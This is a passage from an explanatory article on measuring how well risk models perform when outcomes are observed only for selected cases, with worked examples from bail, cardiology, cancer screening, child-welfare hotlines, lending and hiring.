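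The doctors might still have had good reasons, not visible in the records, for leaving high-risk patients untested. A patient who looks high-risk in the records may have an obvious muscle strain, or may be too frail for treatment. The researchers addressed this by comparing shifts, because some shifts test more than others and patients don't choose which team is on duty when they arrive with chest pain. If the doctors' reasons were good, these patients should gain nothing from arriving during a shift that tests more.

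Among the patients the algorithm ranked riskiest, those who arrived during high-testing shifts were less likely to die. Extra testing had no clear benefit across all patients, because most of the extra tests went to people at low risk. The lower mortality among the riskiest patients supports the algorithm's ranking of patients who often go untested, for whom an evaluation on tested patients provides no evidence.

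However, the study does not give an AUC for the full population. Releasing a defendant shows whether they return to court, but testing a patient also leads to treatment, which can change whether the patient survives. A difference in deaths between shifts therefore measures the benefit of testing and treatment, not how many untested patients had blocked arteries.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

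To calculate a metric for the full population, an analyst needs to know what would happen if nobody were detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated this for New York in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

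In the two-judge example, 17.1% of released defendants fail at a release rate of 70%, and 20.0% fail at a release rate of 90%. Extending a straight line through these points gives a failure rate of 21.4% if all defendants were released. This implies that 34% of the lenient judge's 10 detainees would have failed.

The answer depends on the trend continuing. If the 10 people the lenient judge detained were the most dangerous, and 60% of them would have failed if released, the rate for everyone would be 24%. But whatever the shape of the curve, the true rate for this caseload is between 18% and 28%, because 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants are known to have failed and 10 have unknown outcomes.

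Such limits would be nearly useless at the company Li and colleagues studied. If the most lenient screener interviewed 8% of applicants and the company hired a tenth of those interviewed, the share of all applicants it would hire if it interviewed everyone could be anywhere from 0.8% to 92.8%. Extrapolation is therefore reasonable in courts that release most defendants, but it is mostly guesswork for an employer that rejects 95% of applicants.

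Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated the average risk of white and Black defendants and concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates was not due to differences in risk. An analyst evaluating a model can instead extrapolate separately within each band of predicted risk. The estimated failure rates and the number of people in each band are enough to calculate the model's calibration, Brier score and AUC for the full population. The estimates will be least reliable in the high-risk bands, where even lenient judges release few people. In later work on New York bail algorithms, the three economists found that correcting for the missing outcomes also made predictions more accurate.

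*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and develops a more general learning method based on how cases are assigned to decision-makers. It also cites earlier work that uses these assignments to calculate upper and lower limits on a risk score's performance. These limits do not require a trend line, but they are wide when even the most lenient decision-maker rejects many cases.

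### Checking whether the comparison is fair

All these methods require comparable groups of cases, which many workplaces don't have. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that child-abuse hotline workers on weekend or night shifts may take very different calls from their colleagues. If night workers investigate more calls because the calls are more serious, an analyst who treats them as lenient will misjudge the calls that day workers screened out. Comparing workers on the same shift helps, as does checking that leniency is unrelated to the cases' recorded characteristics, although this check can't detect differences in unrecorded ones.

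Even with random assignment, a decision-maker's leniency may be tied to the outcome through something other than the decision itself. Suppose lenient judges also order reminder calls for the people they release. Their defendants will miss fewer court dates, and an analyst will conclude that the borderline defendants were safer than they were. Similarly, a shift that tests more patients may also have more nurses or admit more people to the hospital, and patients randomly assigned to that shift are exposed to all of these differences.

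Many leniency studies also assume that all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Economists call this monotonicity. In the two-judge example, it means that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did. Suppose instead that the lenient judge would have released 25 people the strict judge detained, 10 of whom would fail, and detained five people the strict judge released, four of whom would fail. The lenient judge still releases 20 more people and has six more failures, so the analyst calculates a failure rate of 30%. But the rate among the 25 people whom only the lenient judge would release is 40%.

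Decision-makers with different levels of skill will often disagree in this way. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all the radiologists had ranked patients in the same order.

Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient screeners had similar preferences, and that lenient screeners were more generous by about the same amount at every level of the model's score. This makes large violations less likely, but two screeners can favor the same kinds of applicants and still disagree about individuals. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) offers a weaker assumption that requires a consistent order only among judges who share observed characteristics. Judges with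 different characteristics may differ in skill and in how they rank defendants.

Contraction doesn't require monotonicity. It compares failures under the strict judge's decisions with failures under the combined decisions of the lenient judge and the model, and random assignment is enough to make that comparison fair. But the lenient judge's skill still affects the result, because an especially perceptive judge may detain the people the model would have wrongly released, making the model look better than it is. Repeating the test with several lenient judges would show how much the result depends on any one of them.

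Extrapolation can also tolerate some disagreement between judges about the order in which they would release people, because at a release rate of 100% everyone is released and the order no longer matters. However, differences in skill can distort the trend across judges so that it leads to the wrong endpoint. If the most lenient judges are also the least skilled, failures will rise too quickly with leniency, and the extrapolated line will overestimate the risk of the full population.

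### Cases that every expert rejects

Differences in leniency cannot make up for a lack of overlap. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, adding more judges who do the same will not help.

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed treating the agreement as evidence. They first trained a model to predict whether a hotline worker would investigate a call, a task with complete records because every call has a decision. If the estimated chance of investigation was below 5%, they added the call to the training data as a negative case, assuming that experts who nearly always screen out such calls are right to do so.

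The method was tested on 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, using the first referral for each child and more than 800 variables. On the real outcomes, it made no visible difference to the overall trade-off between catching cases and raising false alarms, probably because few calls were almost certain to be screened out, so the method added little data. It also did not solve the problem of hidden information. If workers disagreed about similar-looking calls because of something missing from the file, those calls did not count as consistent rejections and were left out of the added data.

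A hotline call is usually handled by only one worker, so analysts can't directly observe whether other workers would have made the same decision. In the 2021 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred agreement by estimating how strongly each worker's past decisions influenced the model's prediction for a call. If the prediction had high confidence and didn't depend mainly on one worker or a small group, they treated the workers as consistent. This method does not require calls to be randomly assigned to workers.

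The later paper also used agreement among workers to correct the outcome that the model learns to predict. Hotline models usually predict whether a child will enter out-of-home care, but some children at risk get other help and stay with their families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found calls that workers consistently treated as high-risk even though the recorded outcome did not reflect that risk. Learning from the workers' decisions significantly improved the model's precision on such calls.

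However, using expert agreement to evaluate a model is circular. Suppose workers always screen out a certain kind of call, and 50 of 1,000 such calls concern children who are in danger. If we label all 1,000 as negative in the test data, a model that correctly flags those 50 will get 50 false alarms, and a model that screens out every call, as the workers did, will get a perfect score on these calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether the consistent decisions affect demographic groups unevenly, but an uneven pattern could reflect either bias or real differences in risk. Finding out whether the workers were right would require outcomes from another source, such as later hospital records for the children whose calls the workers screened out.

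## Following patients who were never tested

Unlike a bank that refuses a loan, a hospital that skips a test can sometimes find out later what it missed, for example when the patient comes back with a heart attack. Medical researchers can therefore check some of the cases the filter removed, and they have one of the oldest corrections for the rest.

### Verification bias in a screening program

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of a program that scans 500 people for cancer. Only a biopsy can settle whether someone has the disease, and most people with a normal scan don't get a biopsy.

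| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Of the 55 biopsied people with cancer, the scan flagged 50, a sensitivity of 91%. Of the 60 without cancer, it cleared 35, a specificity of 58%. The scan seems to catch nearly every cancer but also to raise many false alarms.

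Both figures are wrong because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The biopsied group therefore includes too few people with cancers that the scan missed, which makes sensitivity look too high, and too few healthy people with normal scans, which makes specificity look too low.

The correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales each row of the table back up to its full size. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, so the method assumes that about 67 of all 100 did. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 of all 400. In general, if n is the number of people with a given result and p is the share of the verified ones who have the disease,

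corrected sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋),

where + and − stand for abnormal and normal results. Here that is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%. The same steps give a specificity of 350 / (350 + 33), or 91%. The scan actually misses many cancers and raises few false alarms.

An analyst who reported only the AUC would not notice the difference, because the AUC is 0.75 before the correction and 0.74 after it. For a yes-or-no test, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Chang and Wiens study the practice of counting everyone without a biopsy as healthy. Here, that practice would make the scan look excellent, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. The roughly 45 undiscovered cancers among people with normal scans would count as correct results.

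### When the correction fails

The method assumes that, among people with the same scan result, doctors choose whom to biopsy without regard to anything else related to the disease. This means outcomes are missing at random given the test result. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out that researchers can't test this assumption with the data at hand. They recommend filling in the missing results using everything recorded about each patient, but this helps only if the records include the doctors' reasons.

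Suppose doctors biopsied 40 of the 400 people with normal scans because each of the 40 had a lump. Their cancer rate of one in eight would then be too high for the other 360. If only 2.5% of the 360 had cancer, the true sensitivity would be 83%, closer to the uncorrected 91% than to the corrected 57%.

The result also varies by chance, because it depends heavily on the few missed cancers that happen to be found. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a program that screened 5,000 people with a test whose true AUC was 0.75. In the simulation, 10% of people, mostly those with high test results, had the definitive examination. The corrected AUC was about right on average, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the definitive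 examination would be about as precise.

They found the same weakness in published work. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. The estimate from a heart-scan study, which found 32 missed cases, was much more stable. Its corrected sensitivity of 65% would have changed by only three percentage points if the study had found 25 or 40 missed cases instead.

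The surest way to avoid verification bias is to give everyone the definitive test. Froelicher and colleagues (1998), in *The electrocardiographic exercise test*, recruited 814 patients with chest pain who agreed to have both an exercise ECG and an angiogram. When doctors read the ECGs by eye, sensitivity was 45% and specificity was 85%. The pooled figures from 132 other studies were 68% and 77%, and verification bias would produce differences in these directions. The group was still partly filtered, because a quarter of the patients had been tested earlier.

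### When a model's own alerts remove the outcomes

A filter can also appear after a hospital starts using a model. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict whether the results of three common blood tests would be abnormal, so that doctors could get an alert when a result was predictable enough to skip the test. For each blood test, they took 60,000 orders from Stanford's hospitals and clinics, trained the model on orders from 2015 to 2018, and evaluated it on 10,000 orders from 2020.

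Corbin and colleagues then simulated what would happen if doctors followed every alert. The hospital would stop collecting results for the cases that were easy for the model to predict, leaving mainly ambiguous cases for anyone monitoring it. The AUC on the remaining results was up to 20% lower than on all the orders. The researchers warn that a team monitoring this number might scrap a model that was working well.

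Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of them, each result it collects this way stands for 20, so it gets a weight of 20. In the simulation, the weighted AUC matched the true one but became less precise as the withheld share shrank. Results from doctors who override an alert can't serve the same purpose, because the doctors may have reasons that the record does not contain. Corbin and colleagues therefore treated those results as missing.

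The simulation had true outcomes for every case because it included only tests that doctors had ordered. For untested patients, researchers need another source of outcomes.

### Later events as a substitute for the test

One way to learn whether an untested patient had a disease is to see what happens to them afterwards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, so the researchers followed the other 74 to see whether signs of a clot appeared.

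A later event is a proxy outcome, a recorded result used in place of the one the researchers want. The two can differ in what counts as disease. De Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis. A pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in a removed appendix, but a patient with the same few cells who goes home may recover untreated and count as healthy.

De Groot and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of a quick check for elbow fractures, in which doctors ask patients to straighten the injured arm. The study planned to X-ray patients who could not straighten it and to phone the others 7 to 10 days later, but 181 of the patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray anyway. Using these patients to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone, they found that the check ruled out fractures less reliably than the original study had reported, and fell short of the 97% target.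 They advise researchers to report accuracy separately for each way of establishing the outcome.

### Heart disease that the ECG does not show

Schubert and colleagues used later events to evaluate ECG models on patients whom doctors had never sent for invasive testing. They were concerned that, as described earlier, a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease that doesn't show on an ECG, and so rank untested patients in reverse order of risk.

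In their simulation, Schubert and colleagues varied how doctors chose which patients to test, from testing a random half to targeting tests fully by ECG and symptoms. Invisible disease made up 70% of all cases. A little targeting slightly improved the model's AUC among untested patients, because it removed some of the unpredictable cases from that group. With more targeting, the AUC fell sharply, dropping below 0.5 just past the midpoint of the range and reaching 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. A model trained only on the visible disease remained useful throughout.

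Disease was very common among these simulated patients, since a 70% share means that about a third of all patients had the invisible disease. But the reversal also occurred at lower rates. With fully targeted testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 once invisible disease accounted for 35% to 40% of cases, or roughly a tenth of all patients.

Schubert and colleagues then tried to repair the model by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones.

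| Training method | AUC, untested | Brier score, untested |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the ECG | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the ECG and symptoms | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| Visible disease only, no weights | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weights based on the ECG made no difference because they are the same for every tested patient with a given ECG. If 43% of those patients have heart disease before weighting, 43% have it afterwards. Weights that also reflected the symptoms fixed the ranking, but an analyst can calculate them only if the hospital recorded whatever prompted the doctors to test. A model trained on visible disease alone ranked patients equally well without this information, but its probabilities were less accurate because its risk estimates left out the invisible cases.

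### ECG models on patients who were never catheterized

The real patients had come to the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The catheterized group consisted of 2,437 visits followed within 10 days by cardiac catheterization, the invasive procedure used for an angiogram. The untested group consisted of 65,854 visits followed by neither catheterization nor a stress test. Schubert and colleagues took three large ECG models built by other researchers and trained them further on the catheterized patients to predict who would have revascularization, a stent or bypass surgery to restore blood flow, within 10 days.

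The untested patients have no such outcome, so the researchers checked whether they had a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days, which happened after 12.7% of the visits. These events are an imperfect proxy for missed heart disease, because some missed disease causes no event within a month and some events have other causes.

They also trained separate models on 12-lead ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the data had an angiogram and a detailed diagnosis. Acute coronary syndrome includes two kinds of heart attack, STEMI and NSTEMI, as well as unstable angina, in which blood flow falls without detectable damage to the heart muscle. STEMI produces a characteristic change on the ECG, but NSTEMI may not, and the ECG is often normal in unstable angina. Another model predicted occlusion heart attacks, in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked.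 They then tested all the models on the Boston patients.

| Model's training target | Revascularization, catheterized | Cardiac events, catheterized | Cardiac events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revascularization (three Boston models) | 0.740–0.770 | Not reported | 0.381–0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Occlusion heart attack | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
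| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The figures are AUCs. The three Boston models would have seemed fairly good if evaluated only on catheterized patients, but they ranked risk among untested patients worse than guessing. The heart-attack models scored lower on catheterized patients but much higher on untested patients.

The unstable-angina model ranked untested patients roughly in reverse order of risk. Of the tenth it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. For the occlusion model, the rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome had learned both patterns. Risk was high at both ends of its scores and low in the middle, so its AUC was close to 0.5.

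### How much of the drop comes from the proxy

The main objection is that the first and last columns of the table cover different patients and measure different outcomes. Even among the same patients, a model can predict who will get a stent without predicting who will have a cardiac event.

The middle column shows the two changes separately for the Chongqing models. For the model of any acute coronary syndrome, the AUC fell by 0.17. Changing the outcome while keeping the catheterized patients accounts for 0.11, and moving to untested patients accounts for the other 0.06. For the unstable-angina model, each change accounts for about half of the fall. For both models, the confidence intervals for catheterized and untested patients do not overlap, so the proxy outcome explains a large part of the drop but not all of it.

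Even this comparison is imperfect, because cardiac events aren't directly comparable between the groups. Catheterized patients often receive treatment, which can prevent an event that the model correctly predicted.

In the last column, the patients and the outcome are the same for every model. The heart-attack models had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 there, so the choice of training target mattered. If 30-day events had little to do with heart disease, these models should have failed too.

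Neither comparison shows how much of the fall in performance comes from the change of outcome for the three Boston models, which produced the most striking result, because Schubert and colleagues do not report how well these models predict cardiac events among catheterized patients. They did repeat the evaluation on untested patients with two other outcomes. The AUCs were 0.387 to 0.442 for death within 30 days and 0.385 to 0.497 for cardiac events confirmed by troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The result therefore does not depend on one definition of the proxy, but all three definitions differ from revascularization.

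Revascularization is also a flawed training target because it depends on a doctor's decision to treat. If doctors avoid operating on frail patients, a model will learn to give those patients low scores, though they are more likely to die within a month. This could push the AUC for death below 0.5 even if there is no invisible disease. The researchers excluded some patients whose existing conditions affected their eligibility for testing, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

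The unstable-angina result has another possible explanation. In the Chongqing training data, patients with STEMI or NSTEMI counted as negatives for the unstable-angina model and made up 23% of them. The model could therefore learn to treat an ECG showing a heart attack as a sign of low risk, even if doctors' hidden reasons for testing had no effect. Its AUC for any acute coronary syndrome was already below 0.5 (0.462) among Chongqing patients who had all had angiograms. The NSTEMI model's result also fits this explanation, because that model worked on untested patients even though NSTEMI can occur with a normal ECG.

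The study therefore provides stronger evidence that results on catheterized patients can mislead than it does for any explanation of why. For an ECG model, Schubert and colleagues recommend training on disease that the ECG can show, or adding symptoms and blood tests to the inputs. They also recommend checking the model on untested patients when their later outcomes are available.

### Asking experts what would have happened

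Sometimes following patients cannot supply the missing outcome. Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families may withdraw life support if recovery seems hopeless. The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether they would have woken up. Training a model on data that counts all these deaths as failures to recover would reproduce the doctors' pessimism in its predictions.

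Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to judge 1,431 such patients from one American center. About 40% of these patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and less visible limits on treatment may have played a part in those deaths. Three or more specialists reviewed each case, including brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

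In 36% of cases, all the specialists put the chance at 1% or lower. In 16%, all of them put it higher, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was above 1%. Without such judgments, we can only narrow the share of all the comatose patients with a good outcome to between 26%, if none of the 1,431 would have recovered, and 86%, if all of them would have.

Elmer and colleagues checked the specialists' judgments in two ways. When specialists reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, they usually gave the same answer. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no specialist gave any of them a 25% or lower chance of recovery. But these files covered the whole hospital stay, so they may have contained signs of improvement that a doctor would not have seen when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. When a patient had died,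 the specialists knew it. Nobody can check whether patients given a 1% chance would have recovered 1% of the time or 5%.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these judgments to evaluate models. Their data contained 1,068 patients with a known outcome, 68% of whom recovered, and 1,429 with only expert estimates. They trained one neural network on the known outcomes alone and others on both the known outcomes and the experts' estimates.

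| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate matching | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong matching | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three networks have almost identical AUCs on patients with known outcomes, so that measure alone would barely distinguish them. But for a typical patient who died after treatment stopped, the first network's estimate of the chance of recovery differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. A difference that large could affect whether a family continues treatment.

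This doesn't make the third network the best. Its Brier score is far worse than the 0.218 it would get by predicting the average recovery rate for every patient with a known outcome. Its training counted each known poor outcome 32 times and pulled its estimates strongly toward the experts' low ones, so it gave low chances of recovery even to many patients who recovered. Because most of the experts' estimates were 1% or lower, a model can come close to them by giving every patient a low chance.

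The conflict between the two goals may also come from missing inputs. The experts saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity, but the models had only basic facts such as age, heart rhythm and an early neurological examination. Two patients with identical model inputs may have looked very different to the experts.

Expert judgments can show where a model disagrees with experts, and which deaths should not be counted as certain failures to recover. They can't show that the model's probabilities are correct, and Shen and colleagues say that the estimates are not true outcomes. The experts also trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment makes a bad prognosis come true, so they may share the errors of the doctors who made the original decisions. Elmer and colleagues note that some researchers have instead studied patients in places where the law forbids withdrawing life support or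 doctors rarely do it. More of the real outcomes can be observed there, although doctors may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

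## Estimating full-population performance without a random holdout

A lender that decides every application with one automated scorecard can't compare lenient officers with strict ones. It has inputs for every applicant but outcomes only for those it accepted, and it doesn't learn the others' outcomes later. Several methods are meant to estimate full-population performance from these records alone, and each relies on an assumption in place of the missing outcomes.

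The bank with 1,000 applicants is a convenient test because we know the right answers. It accepted the low and medium bands, which default at 10% and 30%, and rejected the high band, which would default at 70%. Across all applicants, the true default rate is 34% and the three-band model's AUC is 0.79. Among accepted applicants, the default rate is 18.6% and the AUC is 0.66.

### Weighting the accepts

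Inverse-probability weighting counts each accept more than once if people like them were rarely accepted. If π(x) is the chance that the bank accepts an applicant with inputs x, and L is the model's loss on that applicant (the squared error, for example), the estimated mean loss for everyone is

(1/n) × Σ L / π(x),

where the sum covers the accepts and n is the number of applicants. The correction by Begg and Greenes does the same thing with the test result as the only input.

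Suppose the bank had accepted 30 of the 300 high-risk applicants, considering only their band, and 21 of those 30 defaulted. Each of the 30 then counts as ten applicants, and the weighted number of defaulters is 40 + 90 + 210 = 340, which is correct. For the AUC, each pair's weight is the product of its two members' weights. The 21 × 9 = 189 pairs inside the high band count 100 times each, which restores the 18,900 pairs that the filter removed. The 21 × 570 pairs that match a high-band defaulter with a repayer from another band count ten times each, which restores the 119,700 easy pairs. The weighted AUC is 0.79.

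Weighting makes the estimate less precise, especially when few high-band people are accepted. With 30 high-band accepts, the estimated default rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. With only three, each would stand for 100 people, and one more default would raise the estimate by 10 points. Chang and Wiens note that the variance grows roughly as 1/[η(1 − η)], where η is the smallest chance of selection, and that threshold-like rules push η toward zero.

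In the original example, η is zero because the bank accepted nobody in the high-risk band. The formula then gives a default rate of 13%, as if no high-risk applicant would default. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives 18.6%, the default rate among accepted applicants.

Hidden information also biases weighted estimates. When loan officers accepted only the 150 medium-risk applicants without a warning sign, 15 of them defaulted. Weighting counts each accepted applicant twice, which gives 30 defaults among 300 people, or 10%, when the true rate is 30%.

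Banasik and Crook tested weighting on data from the lender that had accepted almost everyone. They built a scoring rule on 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, and treated only the top fifth as accepted. They then estimated each applicant's chance of acceptance and used those estimates to weight the accepted applicants when training a default model. Weighting lowered the model's AUC on a test sample of all applicants from 0.782 to 0.736. When they treated the top two-fifths as accepted, it lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.708.

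Their breakdown of the training sample explains why. Of the 1,289 accepts, the fitted acceptance model would have rejected 167. These 167 people had to represent 5,157 rejects, but only 10% of the 167 defaulted, compared with 39% of the rejects. The simulated policy was a strict cutoff, so everyone's true chance of acceptance was either 0 or 1. The apparent overlap existed only because the fitted model reproduced the policy imperfectly. Estimated acceptance probabilities between 0 and 1 are therefore weak evidence that a lender's decisions were partly random.

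In the same experiment, the unweighted model trained on the top fifth had an AUC of 0.865 on held-out accepts but only 0.782 on all applicants. At Monedo the error went the other way, and the AUC on accepts was too low. A fixed correction to the AUC on accepts would therefore improve the estimate for one of these lenders and worsen it for the other.

### Range restriction and the dispute over hiring tests

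Personnel psychologists usually judge a hiring test by its correlation with job performance, and they correct that correlation with a formula. Let r be the correlation among the people hired, and let U be the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The estimated correlation among applicants is

r × U / √(1 − r² + r²U²).

This formula inverts the one from the pilot-trainee experiment. It assumes that the employer selected on the test itself, that performance rises with the score in a straight line, and that performance varies equally around that line at every score.

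In the loan example, the correlation between band number (1, 2 or 3) and default is 0.25 among accepted applicants. The standard deviation of band number is 1.68 times as large among all applicants, so the formula gives 0.40. The true correlation is 0.52. The estimate is too low because the default rate rises by 20 points from the low to the medium band and by 40 points from the medium to the high band, but only the first increase is visible among accepted applicants. The formula's estimate was also too low for the pilot trainees.

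Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, contend that psychologists in their field had made the opposite error and systematically overcorrected. Some studies test applicants and follow the ones who get hired. Concurrent studies test current employees, whom the employer may have hired by some other method. According to Sackett's team, meta-analyses had applied values of U from the first kind of study to the second.

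A calculation shows how much this can matter. Take an employer that hires the top 30% of applicants and finds a correlation of 0.30 among them. If it hired on the test, bell-curve scores give a U of 1.9, and the corrected correlation is 0.52. If it hired on interview ratings that have a correlation of 0.5 with the test, U is only 1.1 and the same formula gives 0.33. (Selection on interviews strictly calls for a different formula, which also uses the ratings.)

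For concurrent studies without a credible U, Sackett and colleagues recommended making no correction, and concluded that selection procedures predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed their reasoning. Another critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, calls the recommendation "sensational" and objects that it undoes most corrections on the premise that most of the underlying studies were concurrent. Sackett's team replied in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that a correction is appropriate whenever there is enough information to estimate the restriction.

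So both sides would correct the correlation if U were known, but they disagree about what to do when nobody recorded the applicants' scores. Leaving the correlation uncorrected also makes an assumption, that U equals 1. A lender is better off than a meta-analyst because it has the rejects' scores and can calculate U directly. But in the loan example, the estimate was still off by 0.12 even with the correct U.

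### Predicting the missing outcomes

An analyst can also fit an outcome model to the accepts, use it to predict each reject's probability of default, and calculate the metric as if those predictions were right. If μ is the predicted default probability and f is the score of the model under test, a reject's expected squared error is μ(1 − f)² + (1 − μ)f². For the AUC, the analyst weights each pair of people i and j by μᵢ(1 − μⱼ), the chance that i defaults and j repays.

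Unlike weighting, this method produces an estimate for the high band, but the estimate depends on how the outcome model extrapolates. The logistic regression and the decision tree from the earlier example fit the accepted cases equally well.

| Outcome model | Predicted default rate, high band | Estimated default rate, everyone | Estimated AUC of the three-band model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62% | 32% | 0.77 |
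| Decision tree | 30% | 22% | 0.64 |
| Truth | 70% | 34% | 0.79 |

Coston and colleagues describe two versions of this approach. One keeps the real outcomes for accepted applicants and fills in predictions for rejected ones. The other uses predictions for everyone, replacing each accepted applicant's 0 or 1 with a smoother estimate of risk. Both require that there is no hidden information and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance.

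They tried both on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 45% of them. Because nobody knew how the other 55% would have turned out, they simulated funding decisions and defaults using random forests (averages of many decision trees) fitted to a fifth of the applications. Models built with predicted outcomes ranked the full set of applicants better than models trained on funded applicants alone. Testing only on funded applicants overstated the AUC of the models trained only on those applicants. For every method, it also understated the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest.

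This test favors extrapolation. The artificial defaults depended only on recorded inputs, so no hidden information could affect them. The model used to fill in the missing outcomes was also a random forest, the same kind of model that had generated them. The experiment shows that extrapolation works when the outcome model has the right form, but a bank can't check whether its model has the right form for the applicants it rejected.

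Doubly robust estimation combines an outcome model with weighting. Let m(x) be the predicted loss for an applicant with inputs x, and let A be 1 for accepts and 0 for rejects. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [ m(x) + (A / π(x)) × (L − m(x)) ],

summed over all applicants. The first term is the prediction, and the second uses the accepts to correct it. In large samples the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the acceptance probabilities are right.

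In the version where the bank accepted 30 high-risk applicants, the analyst's decision tree predicts 90 defaults in the high band. It predicts nine defaults among the 30 accepted applicants, but 21 of them defaulted. Each of the 12 extra defaults counts ten times, which adds 120 to the prediction. The corrected total is 90 + 120 = 210, which is exactly right even though the outcome model is bad.

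When the bank accepts nobody in the high band, there are no outcomes from which to calculate the correction, so the estimate is the tree's 22%. In the loan officers' version, the outcome model predicts 15 defaults among the medium-risk accepts and 15 occur, so the analyst makes no correction and again reports 10% for the band. The method needs either the outcome model or the acceptance model to be right, but hidden information makes both wrong here, as it did in Ulichney and Coston's hospital simulation.

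### Modelling hidden information directly

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a method that allows for hidden information instead of assuming it away. Applied to lending, it uses two equations:

accept if a(x) + e₁ > 0

default if d(x) + e₂ > 0

Here a(x) and d(x) depend on recorded inputs, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else. The method assumes that e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If officers turn people down for unrecorded reasons that also make default more likely, ρ is negative.

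In the two-step version, the analyst first models the acceptance decisions and calculates the inverse Mills ratio, φ(a)/Φ(a), for each accept, where φ is the bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a. This ratio is the average of e₁ among accepts with those inputs. It is large for someone who looked unlikely to be accepted on paper, which suggests the officer saw something reassuring. The analyst then adds the ratio to the default model as an input. Its coefficient estimates how much the unrecorded reasons mattered, and the fitted equations give default probabilities for the rejects. A related model, the bivariate probit, fits both equations at once.

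The method needs a source of information about ρ. In the officers' example, the bank accepted half of the medium band and 10% of those accepts defaulted. These records fit two explanations equally well: the officers knew nothing and the whole band has a 10% default rate, or the officers were perceptive and the rate is 30%. An analyst could tell the difference with a variable that changed the chance of acceptance but had no bearing on default, such as which officer opened the file. Leniency designs use the same variation. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ comes from the assumed bell curves.

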